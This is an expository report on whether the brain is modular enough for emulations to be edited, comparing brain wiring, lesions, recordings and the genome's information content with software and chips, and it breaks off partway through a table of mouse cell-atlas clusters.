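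Loops explain it, and some software has them too. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2013), in *Hidden Structure*, mapped 1,286 releases of 17 programs and found that most had one dominant "core", a set of files that all depend on one another directly or indirectly. Lin and colleagues found the same kind of set in the fly. The square of the core's share of the files can't exceed the propagation cost. Linux's propagation cost of 5 per cent therefore means that its core held less than a quarter of its files, and the core of the first Mozilla held at most a little over two-fifths. The fly's set holds 93 per cent of its neurons.

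This is probably the best evidence from wiring for Hanson's claim that brains are more tangled than software, but it is less impressive because the links in the two kinds of network mean different things. A link between two files means that the code in one relies on the other, while a link between two neurons means that signals travel along it. A running program sends signals both ways along most of its dependencies, because a routine that calls another passes data to it and usually gets a result back. If researchers mapped how data flows through Linux while it runs, most of the map would probably form one enormous loop, and its propagation cost might be close to the fly's.

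The fly's figure is also an upper limit on influence, because it counts a pair of neurons whenever any route connects them, however weak the effect at the far end. A typical neuron inside the fly's brain receives connections from about 20 others, so losing one input may make little difference to it, and less to the neurons four steps on. The same caution applies to Linux, where most edits to a file don't disturb everything that uses it. But it matters more for a brain, because when nearly every pair of neurons counts as connected, the measure can't distinguish a strong influence from a negligible one. A brain whose modules barely affect one another could score about 90 per cent, the same as a brain with no modules at all.

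*Q* would avoid the problem with loops, but there is little *Q* data to compare. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* reports "a high level of modularity" in the network of software packages that make up Debian, a widely used version of Linux. That doesn't show whether the programs are more modular than a fly's brain, less modular, or the same. No published study appears to have calculated *Q* for a brain and a large program with the same settings.

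### Brains beside a computer chip

In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) used one method to compare a computer chip with the worm's nervous system and two networks of the human brain. The chip was a standard test circuit with 440 nodes. For one of the human networks, they linked two regions if the amounts of grey matter in them varied together across 259 people, which is only an indirect sign that fibres connect them. The other came from scans that traced nerve fibres in five people.

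All four networks had modules within modules. The chip and the worm were more modular than random networks at four successive levels of division, the fibre-tracing network at three, and the grey-matter network at two. These counts don't give a fair ranking, because the grey-matter network has only 104 nodes and runs out of nodes to divide much sooner than the others.

Bassett and colleagues also tested Rent's rule, which an engineer noticed in computer circuits in the 1960s. Under this rule, if a block of a circuit contains *n* components, the number of connections leaving the block grows in proportion to *n* raised to some power *p*. If *p* is 0.75, a block with 16 times as many components has 8 times as many outside connections. If *p* is 0.5, it has only 4 times as many, so large blocks are better separated from their surroundings. A lower *p* therefore means something like greater modularity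 of parts at every scale.

| Network | Nodes | Rent exponent *p* | The same network after random rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chip | 440 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |
| Roundworm | 277 | 0.77 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.05 |
| Human brain, grey matter | 104 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Human brain, traced fibres | 1,000 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |

The chip has the lowest exponent, as one would expect if engineers build more modular things than evolution does, but the differences between the chip and the brains are no larger than the margins of error. The exponents also don't clearly separate the real networks from their randomly rewired versions. The ranges overlap in every row, and for the worm they nearly coincide. This measure therefore can't settle whether brains are more modular than machines.

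There are other reasons to doubt that the exponent reveals much. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* notes that Rent's rule roughly holds for almost every system anyone has measured, almost regardless of what the system does. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017), in *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks*, thought it necessary to develop a test of whether the rule really applies to a given network. *The fractal brain*, a review, still treats whether the rule applies to the mammalian neocortex as an open question.

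A chip also isn't software. Its designers have to fit every component and wire into a small area, so chips are under much the same pressure to limit wiring as brains are. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* attributes the similar exponents to this shared pressure, which led both kinds of system to the same solution. Programmers don't face it, since a routine can call another at the far end of a program as easily as one next to it. Hanson expected brains and software to differ because brain tissue is scarce and computer memory is not. He could therefore accept everything Bassett and colleagues found, because they compared the brain with a chip, where space is also scarce.

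### A bacterium beside Linux

The most direct comparison between something that evolved and a program is *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2010), which uses a bacterium rather than a brain. It compares the gene controls of *E. coli* with the call graph of Linux, a map of which routines call which others. The gene controls can be mapped in a similar way, because some genes make proteins that switch other genes on or off.

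Both networks are hierarchies, but they have opposite shapes. In the bacterium, a few master genes at the top control many genes at the bottom, while in Linux, many routines at the top rely on a few general-purpose routines at the bottom. As a result, the modules in Linux overlap heavily, while those in the bacterium are fairly independent. Yan gave Live Science the example of a computer sending one signal to a printer and another to a monitor, two jobs that are likely to share routines. A cell building two different components might use two separate sets of proteins.

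Here the evolved system is the more modular one, the reverse of what Hanson says about brains. Yan and colleagues explain the difference by how each system changes. Most random mutations to a gene that everything else relies on would be harmful, so selection would remove them. Programmers can keep adjusting a shared routine because they know what it is for and can fix what they break. This counts against the view that evolution always produces tangled systems and people always produce modular ones.

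We can learn much less from it about brains. *The regulatory network of E. coli metabolism as a Boolean dynamical system* describes the part of the bacterium's gene network that controls its metabolism as having essentially no loops, with at most four steps from top to bottom. The fly's brain is very different, because almost every neuron in it can send a signal that eventually returns to that neuron. Brains also change through learning, so learning as well as mutation can adjust a shared circuit.

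The result also depends on what counts as a component. Yan and colleagues used routines inside one program, Linux, as nodes and found that it was organised quite unlike a gene network. In the Debian study, the nodes were whole software packages, and the network looked similar to gene networks, with comparable modularity. Both findings can be true, because packaging a general-purpose routine separately for reuse changes the network of packages without changing what any routine does.

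### Why the scores are not on one scale

That choice affects the score of the two triangles. If a researcher treats each triangle as a single component, the network shrinks to two nodes and one link, and its highest possible modularity score falls from 0.357 to zero, even though the system hasn't changed. It isn't obvious whether the right counterpart of a neuron is a line of code, a routine or a file. A neuron does less than most files but may do more than many lines. A researcher could instead match files with brain regions, of which Lin and colleagues distinguish 78 in the fly, but that would change both networks again.

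*Q* also tends to rise with the size of a network. In a ring of three triangles, each with one link to the next, the best division gives a *Q* of about 0.42. With a hundred triangles, *Q* can reach 0.90, although each triangle has as many outside links as before. The division that gives this higher score puts five neighbouring triangles in each group, rather than separating them all. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns against using *Q* to compare networks of very different sizes, such as a fly's brain with over 100,000 neurons and a program with 1,700 files.

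Sparse networks can also score highly, even without anything most people would call a module. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) shows that trees, networks that branch and never rejoin, have a high *Q*, and that sparse random networks can too, because of chance clumps. Bassett and colleagues' networks ranged in density from 0.4 per cent of all possible links in the chip to 15 per cent in the grey-matter network. Lin and colleagues' fly network, which leaves out connections with fewer than five synapses, has a density under 0.02 per cent. Ódor and colleagues analysed a version of the same fly's brain with slightly fewer nodes but over a million more links. Neither version is wrong, but a score for one doesn't strictly apply to the other.

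Both measures also miss how easily a part can be replaced, which matters a great deal to an engineer. A lamp depends on its bulb, but the standard socket makes the bulb easy to replace. Good programmers similarly fix what each routine receives and returns. This fixed interface lets them rewrite the inside of a routine that a thousand others use. A network diagram shows the thousand dependencies but not the interface that makes them harmless. Linux's overlapping modules may therefore be easier to alter than the call graph suggests. Injuries, implants and recordings can reveal better than a wiring diagram whether brains have anything like these interfaces.

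### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would first define links the same way in both systems. The most natural choice is signal flow, since that is what a connectome records. Researchers would run a program on ordinary tasks and log which routines pass data to which others, and how often. They would then drop the rarest connections, much as Lin and colleagues dropped the weakest synapses, and repeat the analysis with larger and smaller components to check whether the result depends on component size.

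To correct for differences in size and density, researchers could compare each network with scrambled versions of itself that keep the same number of nodes and the same number of links at every node. They could then measure how much more modular the fly's wiring is than its scrambled versions, and do the same for Linux. This correction wouldn't be perfect, because the gap between a real network and its scrambled versions may itself grow with size, so it would also help to pick programs with about as many components as the brain has neurons. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin's comparison of two programs likewise depended on finding versions of similar size, according to TIM Review (2009).

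A better test would measure actual influence instead of possible influence. Someone would alter one component, run the system and count how many other components behave differently by more than some small amount. Loops wouldn't automatically push this version of propagation cost to its maximum. Programmers can do this today by changing a routine and rerunning the program's tests. Nobody can do it neuron by neuron in a living human brain, the system Hanson and Smigrodzki argued about, so that measurement may have to wait until something like an em exists.

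Hanson's "typical software" is no easier to pin down, because programs vary enormously. Mozilla's propagation cost fell to about a sixth of its original value in one year, although the program's purpose, web browsing, did not change. A brain with a propagation cost of 10 per cent would have been more modular than Mozilla in the spring of 1998 but less modular by that winter. Baldwin and colleagues found that the size of the core differs widely even between programs that do the same job. In *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compared matched pairs of programs, one written by a tightly knit company team and the other by a loose community of volunteers. The volunteers' program was more modular in every pair, in some cases by several times. A program's score seems to depend at least as much on who wrote it as on its being software.

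Researchers also study the programs they can get, and a disproportionate share of those are public. When Hanson discussed the generic em, he had in mind decades-old financial code, which firms keep private and have patched many times. If that code is typical, the standard is probably low, and a brain could be more modular than typical software but still very hard to edit. If typical software is more like the redesigned Mozilla, the standard is much higher. Smigrodzki would need to show that the brain meets at least the lower standard, and the wiring measurements don't show that. The fly's enormous loop supports Hanson's stronger claim that brains are less modular than software, but that evidence would be much weaker if a map of the data flowing through a running program contained a loop just as large.

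## Can parts of the brain be removed, replaced or studied alone?

Injuries, operations and implants help show whether an engineer could remove or replace part of a brain without disrupting the rest. In 2016 Smigrodzki relied on the example of people moving a limb through a few hundred electrodes implanted in the brain, without using much of the machinery that normally controls movement. By then, researchers had been using brain injuries to divide the mind into parts for more than a century.

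### Mental modules and selective injuries

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the standard idea of a mental module in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes the nine typical features he listed. A module handles a narrow range of subjects, works quickly and automatically, and produces fairly simple outputs. It has its own neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a regular schedule, and the rest of the mind has little access to its inner workings. Fodor put most weight on the remaining feature, informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use only its inputs and the information it stores itself, not anything else the person knows.

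Visual illusions are the usual example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them.

Encapsulation limits what information a module uses from the rest of the mind, but not how much the rest depends on the module. A spelling checker that uses only its own dictionary is encapsulated. But if the word processor can't save a document until it passes the spelling check, nobody can remove the checker without also changing the word processor. A Fodor module therefore has only part of what this report calls modularity of parts.

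Fodor applied the idea of modularity only to perception and language. He thought that deciding what to believe could not be modular, because anything a person knows might be relevant. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the whole mind is modular, but he had to weaken the definition to say so. His modules can draw on outside information, as long as they can't draw on all of it. Almost any routine in a large program meets that standard. Most of the work that Hanson imagines ems doing would need the kind of thinking that Fodor considered non-modular, so Fodor's theory supports Hanson's position more than Smigrodzki's.

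The main evidence for separate mental systems comes from injuries. If a patient fails one task and passes another, the first task may simply be harder. To rule out difficulty as the only explanation, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs performance on the first task but not the second, and a different injury does the reverse.

Researchers usually conclude from two patients that holding something in mind for a few seconds and storing it for years depend on at least partly separate systems. In 1953 a surgeon treating Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could still repeat a short string of digits, but he could hardly form new lasting memories of facts or events. K.F., whom Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington studied in the late 1960s, could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits,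 but his long-term learning was normal.

Other injuries are just as selective. Some people lose the ability to see colour, see motion or recognise faces, but are otherwise cognitively normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a candidate region for each: V4 for colour, MT for motion and part of the fusiform gyrus for faces.

But a region that is necessary for one task may also do others. Michael Anderson, who has reviewed a large number of brain-imaging studies, argues that most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in many tasks. The "face area" also responds when people look at cars and birds. Broca's area, which researchers once thought was only for producing speech, also helps people recognise other people's actions and imagine their own. An engineer who deleted an em's face area to save computing time might also make the em worse at recognising birds.

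These injuries mostly separate one kind of processing from another, whereas making Smigrodzki's generic em would require separating one memory from another. Molaison's operation left many of his older memories in place and took away his ability to make new ones. Someone preparing a generic em would want to remove older memories and keep that ability.

### The transistor that seemed to run Donkey Kong

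Researchers rarely know enough about a brain to check what they infer from an injury. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and built a simulation that could run the original games.

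Jonas and Kording removed transistors from the simulation one at a time and checked which of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall it could still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors kept all three games from starting, while removing any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Some of the others stopped only one game when removed.

Nothing in the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders. Its transistors do small jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game fails to start if it needs a job that the removed transistor did. But if removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a researcher who had never seen a computer might conclude that it was a Donkey Kong transistor. If removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the two results together would be a double dissociation. The method is misleading here because starting a game involves a great many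 operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results might have meant more if they had made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation.

The chip has modules, including registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, but this experiment didn't reveal them. Removing small pieces can therefore miss real modules and suggest ones that don't exist. Arguments from such experiments that the brain has no modules need the same caution.

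Larger injuries can be more informative. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a hypothetical neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers and picks out those in which only the display is faulty. The damage in these machines overlaps at the video card, which is indeed the part that drives the display. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a whole graphics chip might show roughly which parts do what, though they wouldn't call that understanding.

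Double dissociations are therefore most convincing when the two tasks differ in a single operation and the damage roughly matches a real part. The tests on memory patients come much closer to this than the tests with video games, because researchers could give the patients simple tasks such as repeating digits. But nobody has an independent list of the brain's parts to check the result against. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that we don't know whether the brain can be described hierarchically, as the processor can.

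The chip is also a small example of the copying that Hanson has in mind. Researchers simulated it perfectly using only its wiring diagram and a known rule for each transistor, even though the usual analyses of the resulting data fell far short of explaining how it worked. This doesn't answer the sceptics, because the processor has only one physical type of transistor, and engineers already knew how it behaves. The human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and nobody has a complete rule for any of them.

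### Recording from the whole mouse brain

Recordings can show which parts of a healthy brain take part in a task. In most older studies, each laboratory used its own task and recorded from a few regions it already suspected were important. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, instead had 12 laboratories train mice on the same task and record from almost the whole brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 139 mice.

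A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to centre the patch. It got a drink of water if it turned the wheel the right way; otherwise it heard a burst of noise and had to wait. The patch was sometimes faint or missing, but for long runs of trials it appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, so the mice could do better by guessing the likelier side. They chose correctly in about 81 per cent of trials.

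The experimenters inserted probes 699 times, covering 279 brain areas. The headline figure of 621,733 neurons includes signals that mix several cells. Strict checks left 75,708 clearly separate neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these, from 201 regions.

The researchers tested whether a statistical model could predict an event in the task from the activity of each region's neurons. This can be misleading because a mouse that sees a patch on the left will usually choose left, so a region that represents only the choice may seem to represent the patch. They therefore also looked at individual neurons, comparing trials that differed in only one respect. This test is stricter but can miss weak signals spread over many neurons.

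| Event | Regions that predicted it, out of 201 | Regions that passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Side on which the patch appeared | 40 | 19 |
| Direction the mouse was about to choose | 172 | 120 |
| Reward or noise | 198 | 193 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | not tested this way |

Information about the patch was fairly localised. It reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, but became strong in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120 milliseconds. Information about the coming choice was much more widespread, with some of the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. This roughly fits Fodor's view that perception is more modular than what follows it, although choosing which way to turn a wheel is very different from forming a belief.

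Angelaki and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces a given behaviour, but they couldn't tell whether the different systems contribute differently to a decision. The International Brain Laboratory went a little further in its press release, *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025), announcing that decision-making "is distributed across many regions".

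A brain region can carry a signal about a decision without having helped to make it. Similarly, after a company's board decides to move to another city, an investigator could learn of the decision from the emails of employees who had no part in it. In earlier experiments, researchers sometimes switched off regions that carried decision signals and saw little change in behaviour. The reward signals found almost everywhere may also mostly reflect licking, since the mice lick when they get water.

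Widespread signals would still be a problem for anyone who wanted to edit a brain. Programmers try to avoid global variables, which any part of a program can read, because distant routines eventually come to depend on them. If information about a choice reaches most of the brain, many regions may depend on it in the same way. An engineer could not safely remove the source of that information without knowing which regions those are.

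In *The Entangled Brain*, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa (2023) argues that this sort of dependence is the rule, because regions share an enormous number of anatomical connections and the brain coordinates its activity widely. He thinks the units that perform functions are networks, not single regions. A review of the book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science adds that regions we inherited from distant ancestors went on evolving and formed two-way connections of their own, so evolution did not simply build new structures on top of old ones. If that is right, Smigrodzki can't separate a modular cortex from a tangled lower brain as cleanly as he hoped.

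In *Not Every Thing Must Go*, Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard agree with Pessoa that cognitive neuroscience needs substantial revision, but think he wants to discard too much. Wyble (*In Defense of Modular Thinking*, 2023) accepts that networks can change what a region contributes, and argues for describing the brain in several ways side by side.

The two sides may be closer than they sound, because even Simon's nearly decomposable systems have some connections between their parts. The question is how strong those connections are in the brain. Angelaki and colleagues tested whether activity in one region helped predict later activity in another, and found strong links between regions in all the major divisions of the brain. Most links ran in both directions, and they depended only weakly on distance. This favours Pessoa's view, but not decisively, because two regions can seem to influence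 each other when both are responding to the same movement.

### Living without a hemisphere or a cerebellum

Some people cope surprisingly well after losing a large part of the brain. Surgeons treat certain severe epilepsies by disconnecting a whole hemisphere. *Electrophysiological Sequelae of Hemispherotomy in Ipsilateral Human Cortex* explains that surgeons now leave most of the tissue in place but cut its connections to the rest of the brain so that seizures can't spread. Children who lose the left hemisphere early can still have very good language skills, even though that hemisphere handles most language in most people.

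Modularity, redundancy and relearning could each help to explain such cases, but they predict different outcomes. If the lost tissue was a true module, the patient should immediately and permanently lose whatever it did, and keep everything else. If the tissue was redundant, the patient should lose little at any stage, because other tissue was already doing the same job. If the brain relearns what it lost, the patient should lose a lot at first and recover slowly, especially in childhood, and the surviving tissue should change.

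In the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley took the extreme view that intact cortex could take over any function. *From Action to Cognition* recounts how he damaged different parts of rats' brains and concluded that the amount of cortex he removed mattered, but its location did not. K.F.'s very specific memory problem is hard to reconcile with this view. The hemisphere cases fit a more moderate version, because recovery of language depends heavily on age, as we would expect if the brain has to relearn it. But if Makin and Krakauer are right about the cortex, the right hemisphere probably strengthens an ability it already had rather than learning an entirely new one.

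Adults sometimes do well too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a massive stroke destroyed nearly all of one hemisphere. They compared the activity of seven networks in his remaining hemisphere with the same networks in 20 healthy people. All seven were more strongly connected with one another in his brain than in theirs, which made his brain less modular. We would expect relearning to produce this sort of change, and it may have helped him recover. But the evidence comes from a single patient, and the change could partly be a direct effect of the injury.

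A missing hemisphere is also an odd test of modularity, because the two hemispheres are built on much the same plan. A brain that can work with only one of them may still be unable to work without a part that has no similar counterpart. In epilepsy patients, the diseased hemisphere may have contributed little even before the operation.

The disconnected hemisphere is a rare chance to study a large part of a human brain on its own. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, found that this hemisphere still has activity in the default-mode network, a group of regions usually active together when a person rests. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found signs of reduced consciousness in the isolated hemisphere.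 A hemisphere can evidently keep some of its organisation without the rest of the brain, but coordinated activity at rest doesn't show that it can still do anything useful.

Some people are born without a cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain that has over 50 billion neurons, more than the rest of the brain put together. *Small but Mighty* (Fiez and Stoodley, 2024) reports that every well-studied case showed problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech, and with cognition, such as delayed language and poor results at school. It calls the claim in some popular accounts that these people live normally a "neuromyth". The evidence on the condition is thin, though. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that many people with it die young, that the data on survivors are inconsistent, and that usually a little cerebellar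 tissue remains.

Adults with damage to the cerebellum move and speak with poor timing and coordination, but they aren't paralysed and don't lose language altogether. Fiez and Stoodley say that many of them compensate with spare capacity, other brain systems and deliberate strategies. They may score within the normal range on standard tests, yet be unable to perform at their best or to learn new things easily.

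The cerebellum is therefore separable in that the rest of the brain works without it, but removing it makes many abilities somewhat worse instead of eliminating one. An employer might not notice the loss in an em that did familiar work, but it would matter more in a generic em, whose purpose is to learn new jobs.

Brains tolerate small injuries far better than the games processor did. More than two-fifths of its transistors were so important that removing any one of them stopped every game. Single neurons can matter a lot in worms and flies, but people lose individual neurons without noticing. This shows that large brains are robust, but a robust system can still be very tangled. If many neurons share each job and each neuron contributes to many jobs, losing one does little harm, but no group of them can be removed without disrupting other jobs.

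### Moving a limb with a few hundred electrodes

Smigrodzki thought brain-machine interfaces had already shown that the brain can be divided cleanly. Electrodes record the activity of neurons, and a program called a decoder translates that activity into commands for a limb. He pointed out that even this crude equipment bypasses the cerebellum, some other structures below the cortex and the spinal cord. If engineers can divide the brain usefully with a few hundred electrodes, he argued, they could do much more with an em, because they could read the state of every cell.

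Hanson answered that "this one datum" doesn't show that the brain is any more modular than most software. He thought that calling ems a different type of software, and therefore vastly easier to modify, sounded like wishful thinking.

Hanson's brief answer was correct, because engineers can do the same thing with very badly organised programs. When a firm has an old system that nobody dares to alter, its programmers often write a new program that reads what the old one displays on its screen and passes this to a website. They bypass the old printing and display routines and leave the rest of the system unchanged. This works because the system has readable output, and its success doesn't show how well organised the code is. Brains also have to send commands to the body, so it isn't surprising that engineers can intercept them.

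The mouse recordings weaken the argument further. Researchers could read the wheel's speed from 163 of 201 regions, which can't all be modules for turning wheels. Reading a movement from part of the brain shows that the part contains information about the movement, but not that it works independently of the rest.

"Bypass" is also a little misleading, because a person paralysed by a spinal injury usually still has a working cerebellum, which keeps exchanging signals with the cortex while the person uses the interface. The electrodes skip the route from the brain to the muscles, but the cerebellum may still help prepare the command and help the person learn to use the device.

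That learning makes the success harder to interpret. Engineers fit the decoder to brain activity recorded while the user attempts or imagines movements. The user then watches what the limb does and adjusts, so both the decoder and the brain adapt. If a newly fitted decoder works well at once, the brain was probably already producing a usable signal. If the user improves over weeks while the engineers leave the decoder alone, the improvement must come from the brain, which would show how flexible brains are, as does people's ability to get used to artificial ears. A flexible brain can make up for a poor connection that would crash an ordinary program.

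Smigrodzki made a better argument in the same message, that distinct modules carry out different kinds of memory and learning. The cases of Molaison and K.F. support this. He then concluded that an em could keep its important memories and discard the rest, but evidence that memory has several systems doesn't show that anyone could sort the individual memories within one of them.

Jonas and Kording suggest a stricter test, which is to describe what a region does accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it. They note that some neuroengineers are working towards this for sensory and memory systems. An artificial hippocampus that let a patient like Molaison form lasting memories again would support Smigrodzki much better than a robotic arm does, because the hippocampus lies deep inside the brain and sends its signals mostly to other brain regions.

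## How many separate mechanisms a brain contains

Building an artificial hippocampus would require an accurate account of what that region does. The number of such accounts needed for a whole brain depends on how many separate mechanisms it has. Smigrodzki thought that number was small. Hanson doubted that anyone knew this, because a few principles might need a lot of implementation detail to work. Nobody can count the brain's mechanisms directly, so people debating the number often start with the genome, which limits how much design a brain can inherit.

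### The genome is too small to list the connections

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter is one of four chemicals and carries at most two bits, so the genome can hold up to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This is an upper limit on the design in our DNA. Much of the sequence repeats, and much of the rest concerns livers, bones and the everyday running of cells. A genome's length is also a poor guide to how much design it contains. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times as long as ours.

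The neuroscientist Zador compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. He assumes 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹), so a list of where every connection leads would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

Adding the strength of each connection would lengthen Zador's list by only about an eighth, based on an estimate that a synapse can hold about 4.7 bits. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) made that estimate in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* by comparing pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite in rat hippocampus. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely synapses store a value.

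Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculated the computer storage such a list would need. For 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, the wiring alone takes 0.39 to 0.60 petabytes, depending on the format, which is 500,000 to 780,000 times the genome's capacity. Some researchers estimate 10,000 or more synapses per neuron, which would make the ratio at least ten times larger.

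These figures give the length of a plain list, but a much shorter program may produce the same structure. The length of the shortest program that does so is called the structure's Kolmogorov complexity. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Julia sets, infinitely detailed shapes that a very short formula generates. Zador gives a simpler example, in which the single rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size.

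The arithmetic does show that genes can't specify most of an adult human's connections one by one. Genes could do so in the roundworm, whose roughly 7,000 synapses could be listed in about 7 kilobytes. Its wiring is also largely the same in every member of an inbred strain. Human genes have to supply rules for growing a brain and leave most of the detail to be settled later.

Smigrodzki assumed that learning determines most of the detail in the brain's wiring, at least in the cortex. The arithmetic doesn't establish this, because some of the detail may be neither inherited nor learned. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out that random variation during development also affects wiring, in ways that nobody could predict from the genome.

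The inherited rules could still be numerous. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression. He assigned half of that to the brain, which he equated with a million lines of code. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word takes up. Kurzweil was answering people who thought a brain would need trillions of lines of code. But Microsoft Word and most programs with a million lines rely on more than a few principles.

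A better reason to expect few mechanisms comes from *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, which argues that when evolution has to fit a circuit into a small genome, it tends to find simple patterns that it can reuse. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes how researchers have imitated this by having a small artificial network generate the connection strengths of a larger one. Hanson also theorizes that scarce tissue led brains to replace many similar systems with a few general ones. The pressure towards reuse is probably real, but we can't infer from it whether the human brain ended up with ten mechanisms or ten thousand.

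### What the genome leaves to the cell

The biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's estimate in August 2010. In his first post, which Gizmodo reprinted as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he denied that the genome encodes the brain's design. He said the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings. The brain then develops through interactions between cells, of which biologists understand only a tiny fraction.

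Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome. As *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) notes, both men agreed that this couldn't be done. They disagreed about whether a small genome implies a fairly simple brain.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, argued that the information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts, because later interactions add more. Similarly, counting the transistors in an Intel processor can't show that operating systems and computer games are simple. Even a perfect emulator of the processor wouldn't include the games, which would have to be obtained separately.

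This analogy works well for an adult mind, since a person's language and memories also come from outside. It is less convincing for a newborn's brain. The womb supplies food, warmth and hormones, but probably very little information about how to wire a visual system. The egg cell supplies machinery, but the mother's genes specified most of it. Kurzweil therefore seems right that the inherited instructions are short.

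Myers could still be right that the recipe's length is a poor measure of an engineer's task. "Make a white sauce" is a complete instruction to a cook, but a kitchen robot might need several pages. Genes can be brief because chemistry folds the proteins and carries molecules from cell to cell without further instructions. An engineer would have to simulate that chemistry, which would take enormous computing power, or write a program that reproduces its effects. Such a program might be longer than the genes it replaced, so Kurzweil's figure of a million lines is not an estimate of how much code an engineer would have to write.

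Short instructions can also be hard to interpret. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a type of neural network that compresses pictures and then reconstructs them. In their comparison, development is the reconstruction step. They think this explains why most traits depend on many genes, each with a small effect. If they are right, we shouldn't expect to find one stretch of DNA for each mechanism in the brain.

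This sort of difficulty prompted Hanson's remark to Smigrodzki's mailing list about 100 megabytes of tangled object code. At Kurzweil's rate of 25 bytes per line, 100 megabytes is four million lines. Someone who read a thousand lines every working day would need about 16 years to read them all once, even if they were clear and well documented. Smigrodzki's own search for wiring genes had failed.

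### Most of the volume, little of the design

In *How Good 99% Brains?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticises people who measure progress in neuroscience by the share of the brain's volume that researchers understand. The size of part of a program can be measured by its lines of code, which roughly indicate how hard it is to write, test or understand, or by how much memory and processing it uses. In a video game, a short routine that draws the scenery may take up most of the processing time, while thousands of lines about the plot take up very little.

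Hanson argues that a brain region's volume reflects the resources it uses. His evidence is that activity is roughly similar across regions, which he wouldn't expect if volume reflected the number of lines of "code". The regions that are easiest to understand probably contain the least design. The easiest quarter of the brain's volume might therefore hold 1 per cent or less of its code, and researchers who understood 99 per cent of the volume could still be very far from building anything as useful as a whole brain.

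The cerebellum shows how a large part of the brain could contain few separate mechanisms. Kurzweil described it as one module of four types of neuron, repeated about ten billion times. A researcher who fully understood that module would have accounted for most of the brain's neurons. Myers objected that similar cells are not identical, and that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is as individual as a snowflake. He was right that anyone copying a particular person would have to record those differences. But they need not mean more mechanisms, because the same rules of growth and learning can produce cells that differ from one another.

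Hanson's evidence about activity is thin. It gives some reason to think that volume reflects resources used, but it doesn't show how much design each region contains. When he wrote, nobody had even a rough inventory of the brain's parts, but several now exist.

### What the cell atlases count

A cell's type depends partly on which genes it uses. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured gene activity in about seven million cells from mouse brains and kept the four million with the best data. They then used a computer to group cells with similar patterns of activity into 34 broad classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 "supertypes" and 5,322 clusters. All but 117 of the clusters consist of neurons. The researchers used a second method to locate the clusters in slices of brain.

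| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
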